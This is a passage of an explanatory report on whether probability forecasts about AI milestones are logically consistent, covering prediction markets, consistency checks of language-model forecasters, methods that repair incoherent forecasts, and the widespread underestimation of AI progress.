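Real-money markets can have this problem too. Saguillo and colleagues mention the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, where Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were both declared winners, although Polymarket's system allowed only one right answer.

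Finally, some traders doubt that money will be worth much after AGI. AGI might bring such abundance that an extra dollar hardly matters, or a disaster that leaves nobody to collect. Suppose a trader gives AGI before 2035 a 68% chance and expects a dollar to be worth half as much to them afterwards. The guaranteed dollar is then worth 0.68 × 0.5 + 0.32 × 1 = 66 cents to them, so they would not pay 97 cents for it even if they could also collect tomorrow's interest. This discount can't by itself put prices in the wrong order, because it lowers the value of a Yes share for both deadlines in the same way. But it gives traders a reason not to correct a contradiction once one has appeared.

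### Markets that can't contradict themselves

A market could avoid all these obstacles if its software kept related prices consistent. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such combinatorial markets in the early 2000s, and Gebele and colleagues credit his work as the foundation for trading logically related claims. In these markets, one market maker keeps a probability for every possible combination of answers and calculates all its prices from those, so the prices are always coherent. This replaces the separate pool for each question.

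Suppose the market maker gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving before 2030, 10% during 2030, and 60% later or never. The price of "before 2031" is then 40%. If someone buys "before 2030" until its price reaches 40%, the market maker shrinks the other two possibilities in proportion, to 8.6% and 51.4%, and the price of "before 2031" automatically rises to 48.6%. On Manifold, separate markets for the two deadlines would both have shown 40% until someone noticed.

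Combinatorial markets let people trade on connections between events. A trader who thinks an AGI announcement would make licensing laws more likely can bet that such a law will pass if there is an announcement, without taking a view on whether there will be one. If a later trade raises the market's probability of an announcement, its probability of a licensing law rises too.

SciCast was the best-known attempt. George Mason University ran it from 2013 to 2015 to collect forecasts about science and technology, with funding from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Users could link questions and make conditional forecasts, and the software updated the connected questions whenever a forecast changed. SciCast stopped taking forecasts when the funding ended.

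Several factors probably explain why so few others followed. The number of possible combinations of answers doubles with each new yes-or-no question, so exact prices soon become impossible to calculate unless most questions have only a few direct connections. Someone also has to enter the logical connections, and a mistake is costly. For example, if the software is set up to allow only one winner of a chess title and two players win it, the market has sold shares under a false rule. Most traders also want to bet on one headline question, and conditional bets are harder to explain to them.

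The problem is much simpler for a single family of markets, though. The creator of the yearly AGI markets could have opened one market with linked answers for each year in which AGI might arrive. The price for any deadline would then have been the sum of the prices for the years before it, so the two reversals of April 2025 could not have happened. But someone who wanted to bet on AGI before 2033 would have had to buy shares in every earlier year. A commenter on one of the markets recommended independent answers instead. These put all the deadlines on one page, where a reversal is easy to see, but traders still have to correct it.

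## Tests of AI forecasting systems

It is hard to test whether a person's separate judgments agree, because someone who sees two related questions may notice the connection and adjust an answer. With an AI forecaster, a checker can ask one question and then ask the related one in a new session, where the model has no memory of the first. The same model can answer thousands of questions this way. Andrews recommends giving the model the same role in every prompt, because it isn't clear that a model's answers in different roles should agree. A model told to answer first as an AI enthusiast and then as a sceptic would be following instructions if it gave different probabilities.

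By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as good as the best people on standard questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that frontier models had probably caught up by July. ForecastBench is a regularly updated set of yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and public datasets. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on such questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be luck. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

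AI progress is an exception. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its speed every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

The strongest forecasting systems usually combine a frontier model with a program that guides it through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one, made by the company FutureSearch, whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. Most consistency tests so far have used much simpler forecasters, often a model without web search, so the failure rates they found may not apply to the best systems.

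### Generating the checks automatically

Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) checking an AI system's answers for consistency even when nobody can tell whether they are right. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave an event and its opposite probabilities that did not add up to 100%. Yuan and colleagues recount that early models also forecast that sports records would get better and then worse, which is impossible because a record stands until someone beats it.

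This early work used a different measure for each kind of check, so the scores were hard to compare. Paleka and colleagues replaced those measures with their arbitrage and frequentist metrics and automated the rest of the process.

They first collected questions about events after the models' training data ended, choosing ones whose answers were already known. They took 242 from Metaculus and Manifold and had a language model write another 2,621 from news articles. Most questions written from an article resolve Yes, so the model also produced variants by changing details such as the country.

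GPT-4o then turned the questions into logically related sets, for example by writing the opposite of a question or joining two questions with "and". Joining questions at random would produce strange combinations, such as SpaceX's valuation if Sri Lanka's rice harvest grows by 40%. A model therefore rated 2,000 combinations for relevance, and Paleka and colleagues kept the 200 highest-rated for each check. Another model call rejected any set whose resolution criteria did not have the intended logical relationship. Each forecaster answered every question separately, and Paleka and colleagues used the metrics to score the answers. Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets, 500 for each of the ten checks.

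The weakness of this method is that language models both write and check the logic, so a badly written question could look like a forecaster's mistake. Yuan and colleagues used similar automated steps, then examined 150 approved sets by hand and found no errors. This is somewhat reassuring, because it makes an error rate above about 6% unlikely for each kind of relationship.

### How often the models fail

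The table shows how often o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed each check by the arbitrage metric. It also shows how strongly violations of each check correlated with the Brier score across all forecasters. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | o1-mini failures, platform questions | o1-mini failures, news questions | Correlation with Brier score, platform | Correlation with Brier score, news |
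|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence (nested events) | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| CondCond | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Cond | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| ExpEvidence | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| But | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| AndOr | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |

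o1-mini appears strong on nested events partly because the check is easier to pass. Forecasts for paraphrased questions can fail by differing in either direction, while forecasts for nested events fail only if the narrower event gets the higher probability. If o1-mini ignored the nesting, it should fail about half as often as on paraphrases, or roughly 28% of the time on the platform questions and 27% on the news questions. The actual rates were 27% and 18%. On the platform questions, o1-mini therefore did hardly better than if it had ignored the nesting, unless many of the generated pairs were almost equivalent.

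Newer models have the same problem. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 web search and tested it on ForecastBench questions and related questions written by Claude Opus 4.7. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically missed a total of 100% by about 22 percentage points, and those for complete lists of three or more options missed by about 47 points. Both figures are root-mean-square averages, which give extra weight to large errors. Nested forecasts were again less of a problem. Neighboring events were out of order by an average of 1.9 points, counting correctly ordered pairs as zero.

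### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

When Paleka and colleagues combined all ten checks, the arbitrage metric had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on the platform questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The frequentist metric had stronger correlations, at 0.85 and 0.66. This suggests that consistency could help people compare forecasters before any question resolves.

But a more capable model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlation between consistency and accuracy may mostly reflect general ability. Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The correlations were 0.55 and 0.38, only slightly lower than those for the arbitrage metric. The study also tested few forecasters, and 0.92 is the highest of the 20 figures in the table.

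The conditional checks have high correlations on both sets of questions, so the result is probably not due to chance. One explanation is that a forecaster can't pass them by answering 50% to everything. That strategy passes seven of the ten checks, including Negation, Paraphrase and Consequence. The three it fails are But, Cond and CondCond. In Cond, for example, the chance of A times the chance of B given A is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the forecast for A and B both happening is 0.5. These three checks have the highest correlations on the news questions.

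The same reasoning may explain the negative correlation for Negation. A model whose forecasts stay near 50% will seldom be badly inconsistent, but the arbitrage metric penalizes the same gap more heavily in a more accurate model that gives more extreme probabilities.

Conditional questions also seem to be difficult for AI forecasters. Alexander reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought the models were improving but still behind top superforecasters. This weakness matters because many of the most useful questions about AI milestones are conditional, such as whether a licensing law would follow an AGI announcement.

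### Questions that resolve by 2028

For longer-term forecasts, Paleka and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,000 checks from 900 questions. A language model wrote the questions as if the date were October 1, 2024, on topics such as politics, science and economics. The two published examples are about Australian economic growth and a Swiss referendum on joining the European Union.

GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, failed 7% of the checks on nested events, 49% of those on opposites and 66% of the Cond checks. The 7% can't be compared directly with o1-mini's 18–27%, because the models and questions are different.

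Nobody yet knows whether consistency on these questions correlates with accuracy, because the evidence for a correlation comes from questions that resolved within months. Developers could also train a model to pass the checks without improving its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues suggest that a future benchmark could keep some of its questions secret to prevent this.

### Fifteen models and the stock market

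In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar published a test with a fixed set of questions that have exact logical relations to one another. They took 100 cases, each a stock on a particular day, and showed 15 language models the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. The models gave probabilities for 14 events, each defined as the next day's return falling in one of four ranges or in a combination of them. The researchers asked each question in a separate session. Including additional experiments, the models gave 365,100 answers.

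The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. To make Mistral's forecasts coherent, at least one probability would have to change by about 20 percentage points on average, compared with only 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B. The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings.

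Daily stock returns are so hard to predict that accuracy could hardly have varied much. If returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who ignored the price history and used that distribution for every stock would expect a Brier score of about 0.205, near the middle of the models' range. The hundredfold spread in coherence therefore doesn't mean that coherence and accuracy are almost unrelated.

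The correlation of 0.91 may also be higher than it would be on other kinds of questions. When there is little to know beyond how often each range occurs, a model loses accuracy mainly by giving erratic probabilities, which are usually incoherent too. An arbitrage profit of 0.2 guarantees that some coherent forecast would have a Brier score at least 0.003 better, a noticeable share of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst models. On questions that require more knowledge, a coherent model could easily lose more accuracy by being wrong about the facts.

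Andrews and Sarkar also found more incoherence when the questions had closer logical connections. In one experiment they kept the number of questions the same, but in some sets the answers about two days had to add up to an answer about one. The arbitrage profit was 0.0021 higher for these sets. Forecasts about AI could have many such connections, because the same milestone can appear with several labs, deadlines and thresholds.

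### What stock questions can show about AI milestones

Forecasts of stock returns are easier to check than forecasts of AI capabilities because the ranges can't overlap or leave gaps, and two questions can't differ in their resolution criteria. If a model gives a combined range a lower probability than one of its parts, it has made a mistake. The results show that models break basic rules of probability even when the questions are precise and they have all the relevant data.

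These tests give little evidence of how often models would break those rules on AI milestones. A model can estimate the chance of a stock return by counting similar days among the 60 it has seen, but there is no comparable record of past AGI announcements. Forecasts about AI depend much more on stories about how one development leads to another, and in laboratory experiments such stories led people to rate a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts. But a model might easily keep its forecasts for benchmark thresholds in order, because the numbers make it obvious that reaching a higher score means passing the lower ones.

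The method can be used on forecasts years ahead, so the distance of AI milestones does not rule it out. Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return 2, 5 and 10 years ahead, and the arbitrage profit was between 0.007 and 0.008 each time. This is more than three times the profit for the next day's return, but it did not grow between 2 and 10 years. The long-term prompts were more complicated, so their wording may have caused the increase.

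### Systems made of several models

A forecasting system can produce inconsistent probabilities even if every model in it is coherent. In May 2026, Kotawala described a system that forecast which sector would produce the largest stock market debut by a US AI startup in 2026. The options were infrastructure, model labs, applications and other. Four models each answered a yes-or-no question about one sector, without seeing the other options, and their probabilities added up to 250% instead of 100%.

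No single model's answer was inconsistent, because any probability is coherent as the answer to a single question. Each model may have based its probability mainly on how well its own sector was doing, much as people do when they judge how strong a case seems.

Kotawala's theorem applies to systems that take each answer from the component responsible for that question. If no logical rule connects questions that belong to different components, coherent components always produce a coherent system. If there is such a rule, the combined answers can break it even when each component is coherent.

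Suppose one model forecasts the probability that a benchmark score will be at least 90%, and another forecasts the probability that it will be at least 80%. The nesting rule requires the second probability to be at least as high as the first. The two models can still break this rule, for example by giving 30% for a score of at least 90% and 20% for a score of at least 80%.

The theorem shows that contradictions are possible but not how common they are, so Kotawala measured how often they occur. Four mid-sized models forecast sets of related questions, and Kotawala adjusted each model's answers to make them coherent. A program then picked a model at random for each question and combined the selected answers. Counting even tiny violations, the combined forecasts were incoherent for 94% of complete lists, 66% of opposites, 43% of "or" questions and 33% of "and" questions.

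Stronger models made smaller errors, but 98% of the complete lists from a group that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were still incoherent. The average distance from a coherent forecast fell from 0.118 to 0.072. For a list with four options, this would reduce the error in the total from about 24 percentage points to 14.

Differences between the models explain only part of this. When Kotawala used four runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of four different models, 22% to 60% of the average distance remained, depending on the kind of question.

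### No single picture of the future?

These failures may occur because a language model has no single picture of the future from which it derives all its answers. It may instead have one, but random variation or irrelevant details in the prompt distort its answers.

Random variation between runs causes some of the inconsistency, but how much depends on the forecaster. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each stock question five times, 95% of the answers were identical in every run. Averaging the runs made little difference because the model kept giving the same contradictory answers. Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of GPT-5.1, which reduced the squared violations on opposites and complete lists by 42%. If independent noise in each run were the only cause, the reduction should have been 90%, so noise accounts for slightly less than half of the squared violations. Noise probably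 matters more for this forecaster because each run does its own web search and may find different articles.

Kotawala also tested models at a temperature of zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness in their answers. The contradictions remained, and for opposites and "or" questions they were larger than before.

Andrews and Sarkar tested the effect of irrelevant details by adding short notes from the person requesting the forecast, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Most of the notes made the answers significantly less coherent, and some increased incoherence as much as tenfold. A remark that the person's gut feeling was about 70% and an expression of optimism had the largest effects. A tenfold increase still brings GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence to only about 0.02, or two percentage points, so a very consistent model became moderately inconsistent.

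A note that appears in every prompt can still make a model's forecasts contradictory. Suppose a model would give an event 30% and its opposite 70% without the note. If the note mentions 70% and this moves each answer a tenth of the way towards that number, the event rises to 34% and the opposite stays at 70%, so the total is 104%.

The models are usually much more consistent when they get related questions in the same prompt. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 stock questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent, with errors no larger than rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped. But pairing questions with a weaker logical connection made the answers less coherent, so answering several questions at once doesn't by itself explain the improvement.

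*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found a similar pattern with three models and 30 groups of questions about future events. When each question had its own chat, almost every model broke almost every rule in more than half of the groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026 and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. When the questions came one after another in a single chat, Gemini's violation rate fell to 10%, and another model, Gemma 4, broke a rule in only one of the 30 groups.

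These rates come from a small sample, and Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, however small. Each group of nested questions had six thresholds, so 15 pairs in each group could be in the wrong order. The difference between separate chats and a single chat is still large enough to be convincing for Gemini and Gemma.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a view of the future that carries over from one conversation to the next. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to establish because consistency within a chat doesn't require a view of the future either. A model that has just given an event a 40% chance can subtract to get 60% for the event not happening, whatever it would have said if asked about that first.

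Asking the same set of related questions in several different orders, each in a new chat, would help show whether a model has a stable set of forecasts. If the answers were coherent within every chat but varied between chats, the model would be constructing a new set of forecasts each time. Averaging answers over many wordings of each question would also help, since repeating one wording can't remove an error that the wording causes. If those averages were coherent, the model could plausibly have a stable set of forecasts that individual wordings distort.

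The evidence so far best fits a model that has learned the rules but makes a new estimate for each description of an event. Support theory describes people in much the same way. It isn't clear that people would do better under the same conditions, because nobody can erase a person's memory between questions. In the Irish weather experiment, where people could remember their earlier answers, the sum that should be zero under the AndOr check had a standard deviation of 27 points. o1-mini's failure rate of 57–65% on that check may therefore not be unusually high.

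### AI milestones

None of these researchers reports a separate result for AI milestones. The closest examples are Kotawala's, about stock market debuts, and a group of questions from Filbry and colleagues on whether Anthropic's valuation would reach each of six levels between $1 trillion and $1.75 trillion by the end of 2026. Both concern the business of AI rather than what AI systems can do.

A checker could test a model directly by giving it the AI Impacts definitions of HLMI and FAOL in separate sessions and asking for the probability of each by 2035, 2045 and 2075. Unlike the surveys, this test could show whether a single forecaster puts the two milestones in the wrong order. At the $8 per forecast that Astral Codex Ten paid, asking 20 such questions ten times each would cost $1,600.

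A language model that gave HLMI an earlier date than FAOL might be repeating published averages instead of making its own mistake. Its training data probably included information about the AI Impacts surveys and the Metaculus questions, or it could find them online. Blocking those websites would prevent the model from looking up the averages, but it could still reproduce them from its training data. A checker could reduce the problem by writing pairs of nested milestones that no survey has used.

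## Whether making forecasts consistent makes them more accurate

The correlations in the previous section suggest that consistent AI forecasters tend to be more accurate. But removing contradictions doesn't necessarily make a forecaster more accurate, because someone who knows little about AI can make their probabilities add up without learning anything about it.

Removing a contradiction can still help, because it combines two estimates of the same thing. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI safety law a 50% chance of passing and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of not passing. The second answer implies a 40% chance that it passes. Projection replaces the two estimates with their midpoint, 45%. If they differ because of random error, the midpoint will be more accurate on average than either one. If both are too low because the forecaster hasn't heard that the law has gained supporters, the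 midpoint will be too low as well.

The benefit of making forecasts consistent depends on how much of their error is random. Suppose a forecaster's estimates are 30 points too low on average, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 10 points. The expected squared error of one estimate is 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10. Averaging two independent estimates halves the random part, which reduces the expected squared error by 5%, to 0.095. If the estimates were not systematically too low, the same averaging would halve the expected squared error.

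### Adjusting and weighting human judges

In *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2008) developed a way to combine the forecasts of experts who contradict themselves and skip questions. The method finds coherent probabilities close to the whole group's answers. On real forecasting data, it was fast, and its accuracy compared well with that of rival methods.

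This method corrects the group's forecasts, but researchers can also use incoherence to decide how much to trust each forecaster. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011) did this in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, using nearly half a million estimates that roughly 16,000 people made about the 2008 US presidential election. Giving more weight to people who seemed more credible, partly because their answers were more coherent, produced better forecasts than a simple average.

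Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, combined the two approaches. In two studies, they asked people extra questions logically related to the ones of interest. They used the answers to adjust each person's forecasts, then gave more weight to people whose answers were more coherent. The combined forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than a simple average.

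Suppose two people forecast which of three labs will be the first to announce AGI. One gives the labs 50%, 30% and 20%. The other has no idea and answers 50% for each, for a total of 150%. Projection lowers each of the second person's answers to 33%. If the first person then gets three times the weight of the second, the combined forecast is about 46%, 31% and 23%, compared with 50%, 40% and 35% for the simple average. Karvetski and colleagues note that people often say 50% when they mean that they don't know, and that their method reduces the resulting error. The extra questions matter because someone who gives 50% to both an event and its opposite looks coherent.

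*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reported a larger gain. Intelligence analysts judged how likely it was that a person belonged to each of four tribes, using information from which the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. Making each analyst's answers add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts reduced the mean error by 61%. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a structured method that intelligence agencies recommend, did not improve accuracy.

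These gains don't show how much the repair itself contributes. The 61% includes the benefit of averaging many people's answers, which usually helps even without any repair. The 30% is a best case and comes partly from weighting. The analysts also had all the information they needed, so their errors came from faulty reasoning. Forecasts about AI in 2035 go wrong mainly because nobody has the relevant information, and adjusting the numbers can't supply it.

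### A forecaster that repairs its own answers

Paleka and colleagues tried to build a better AI forecaster by repairing its contradictions automatically. Their system, ArbitrageForecaster, takes an ordinary language model and answers each question in three steps:

1. It writes one or more logically related questions, such as the opposite of the original.
2. It asks the model for a separate forecast on each.
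3. It moves the forecasts to the coherent values that a bettor would choose in order to guarantee the largest profit, and returns the value for the original question.

If the model gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, the system returns about 45% for the event.

A system built this way can still produce inconsistent forecasts. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts 50% for a question, 60% for a paraphrase of it, and 70% for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster would answer the original question with about 55%, the midpoint of 50% and 60%. If a user asked the paraphrased question instead, the system would paraphrase it again and answer about 65%, so the two answers would still be ten points apart.

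Repeating the procedure on the system's own answers can narrow such gaps, but each extra round doubles the number of forecasts needed for a pair of questions, so four rounds can take 16. Paleka and colleagues tried up to four rounds with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The system became more consistent on the checks it was repairing, and additional rounds increased the improvement. The improvement was largest for opposites, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for ExpEvidence, which compares a forecast with the weighted average of two conditional ones. Repairing opposites and paraphrases together improved both.

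But the system did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate. Because of the cost, Paleka and colleagues tested only a few versions with one small model, so a version that used all ten checks might do better. The repair probably failed because asking the model about the opposite of an event added no information about the event. It could then remove some random variation but not the errors that came from missing information. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes most of the checks, so passing more of them does not guarantee better accuracy.

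### Reading the reasoning behind each forecast

Yuan and colleagues argue that a system can repair contradictions better if it takes into account why the forecasts differ. In their example, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. One forecast may be based on how the party chose its candidate, and the other on the economy and the polls. Projection moves both forecasts to 45% without using that reasoning. A system that reads both arguments can use all the evidence and might conclude that one forecast was much better founded.

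The method starts with a question from ForecastBench. Claude Opus 4.7 then writes related questions about the opposite outcome, the other options in a complete list, and a series of nested events. Each group averages about seven questions, including the original.

GPT-5.1 then researches each question separately on the web and returns a probability, a short explanation, the main reasons for and against, and the main uncertainties. To keep it from finding the answers, Yuan and colleagues allowed only sources from before each question's release. They also blocked prediction-market sites so it couldn't copy a price.

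In the last step, a smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the questions in the group with their forecasts and reasoning. It predicts "yes" or "no" for each question, and the probability it assigns to "yes" becomes the revised forecast. Yuan and colleagues trained it on earlier ForecastBench questions with three goals of roughly equal weight: a good Brier score on the original questions, few contradictions within each group, and small changes to GPT-5.1's forecasts.

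The method was tested on 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Violations fell by 89% for opposites, 90% for complete lists and 83% for nested events. The figures for opposites and complete lists are based on squared errors, so they make the remaining contradictions look smaller than they are. The probabilities in a complete list typically missed a total of 100% by 47 points before the method was applied and by about 15 points afterwards.

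### Where the gain in accuracy came from

Yuan and colleagues also tested simpler methods and versions of their own method with a part removed. The table shows how each changed GPT-5.1's original results. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Violations, opposites and lists | Violations, nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the goal of consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
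| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained on ten runs of the same question | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| GPT-5.1 in place of the trained model | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Trained without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| GPT-5.1 told to remove every contradiction, without the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

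The two methods that removed every contradiction are among the three least accurate. When the trained model was given only the questions and probabilities, without the reasoning, its accuracy gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, but it still removed about four fifths of the contradictions.

The goal of consistency seems to have added nothing to accuracy. The gain was 9.3% with that goal and 9.7% without it, a difference well within chance. Related questions weren't necessary either. When the model instead read ten separate attempts at the same question, with the reasoning for each, the gain was 8.9%, which is also not significantly different from the full method's gain.

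The accuracy therefore came mostly from letting a trained model read several pieces of research, not from a simple statistical correction. Pulling the forecasts in each group towards their average improved the Brier score by only 0.9%, and pushing every forecast further from 50% made it 1.7% worse.

Yuan and colleagues write that improving accuracy and consistency together requires the reasoning, the related questions and the goal of consistency. This describes the table fairly, but only the reasoning clearly mattered for accuracy. The goal of consistency is still worth including because it removed most of the remaining contradictions without measurably reducing accuracy, which is useful to someone who plans to use several of the forecasts in one decision.

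The results may not carry over to large sets of related AI milestones. Yuan and colleagues say that cost and running time kept them from applying the method to large numbers of related forecasts. The method also needs someone to specify how the questions are connected. The test questions all came from ForecastBench and covered sports, economics, elections, technology and other subjects, and most were about values in regularly updated datasets.

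### Why projection's guarantee is not enough

Projection's guarantee applies to the total squared error over a family of questions, not to the error on each question. But Yuan and colleagues scored only the original question in each family, because they didn't have outcomes for most of the questions Claude wrote.

In the election example, suppose the true probabilities are 40% for winning by at least 1% and 30% for winning by at least 5%. When projection moves both forecasts to 45%, their total squared distance from the true probabilities falls from 0.040 to 0.025. But the forecast for winning by at least 1% was exactly right at 40%, so projection made it worse.

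Yuan and colleagues' test results include a real example of this. They could score forecasts on the opposite of a question too, because its outcome is known whenever the original's is. A consistent forecaster would get the same Brier score on both versions, because a 70% forecast for an event and a 30% forecast for its opposite have the same error. GPT-5.1 scored 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their opposites, so asking the opposite question made its forecasts noticeably worse.

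Projection treats the two forecasts as equally reliable. If it used only the opposites, each new forecast would be the midpoint of the original and the one that its opposite implied. The squared error of a midpoint is the average of the two squared errors minus a quarter of the squared gap between the forecasts. With the published averages, that gives

(0.152 + 0.176)/2 − 0.047/4 ≈ 0.152.

The score on the original questions would have been almost unchanged. The total for the original questions and their opposites would have improved from about 0.328 to 0.305, but nearly all of that gain would have come from the opposites, which nobody needed forecasts for. The 2.8% gain in the table came from a projection that also used the lists and nested events, so these seem to have helped more.

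A forecaster with evidence about which questions it answers best can be more accurate if it gives those forecasts more weight when resolving a contradiction. For AI milestones, this might mean trusting the forecast for a clearly defined benchmark more than the forecast for a vaguely defined kind of AGI. Judging which forecast is more reliable takes knowledge of the subject, which the contradiction itself doesn't provide.

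### Training models to be coherent

Developers could also train a model to give coherent answers in the first place. Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit as a penalty during training. A program can calculate this profit from the model's answers without knowing any outcomes, so developers could apply the penalty to questions about 2040. Andrews says this can't replace other training, because a perfectly coherent model could still make terrible forecasts.

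Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training might leave contradictions in place because a language model learns to predict text by many authors who disagree. Suppose half of the authors in its training data think AGI will arrive by 2035 and half think it won't, and that 70% of the believers write casually and 70% of the doubters write formally. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give AGI by 2035 a 70% chance in casual text and a 30% chance in formal text. Every author is consistent, and so is the model as long as the style stays the same. But a user's choice of style is not evidence about when AGI will arrive, so the 40-point difference is a contradiction, and more data of the same kind would not remove it.

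To correct this, Dragonevskiy trained small models against a program that looked for profitable bets against their answers. The profit available from inconsistent answers to a claim and its opposite fell about a hundredfold. But half of the training runs produced models that gave uninformative answers. A model can avoid such bets by assigning 50% to every claim and its opposite.

Adding a second goal that rewarded the model for probabilities that matched the facts solved this problem without reducing accuracy on the experiment's tasks. The largest model tested, with 7 billion parameters, gave almost perfectly coherent answers, but part of that coherence came from overconfidence, since the model was close to certain about most items. A model that gives every claim a probability of either 0% or 100% can be coherent and still be wrong about half of them. Dragonevskiy adds that the training did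 nothing to stop models from stating false facts.

Training for accuracy seems to make models more consistent. According to Andrews, Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions, and it broke fewer of the rules that Paleka and colleagues test, even though consistency was not a goal. The version that Yuan and colleagues trained without a consistency goal also had 37% to 52% fewer violations. Better forecasting removes some contradictions as a side effect, which helps explain why consistent models tend to be accurate even though removing contradictions directly often leaves forecasts about as accurate as before.

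### Errors that leave no contradiction

Consistency can do little to make forecasts more accurate when forecasters are wrong in the same direction, as forecasts of AI progress show. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

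Todd's own forecasts were more optimistic than most, but some were still far too low. In August 2025, Todd expected the best score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. These two forecasts are consistent with each other, but the actual score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI systems had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

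Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. However, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

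The largest errors were in mathematics. Todd reports that in the fourth AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd gave a 7% chance of AI doing so by December 2027. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave it a 5% chance of happening that year.

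This happened within months, when OpenAI announced on September 8 that its AI had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that the equations can sometimes "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). According to OpenAI's account, which Willison (2026) quotes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, its AI agents found the solution in about 88 hours and took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it by computer.

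A single surprise doesn't prove that a 5% forecast was unreasonable, since one in 20 such events should happen. The same forecasters had underestimated AI on many other questions, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation. But those misses aren't independent evidence, because most of them depend on how fast AI is improving.

No consistency check would have found the error in a 5% forecast that AI would solve any Millennium Prize problem in 2026. The same forecaster could have given 95% to AI solving none, 2% to it solving Navier–Stokes and 1% to it solving the Riemann hypothesis. Those forecasts are coherent, so projection would leave them unchanged.

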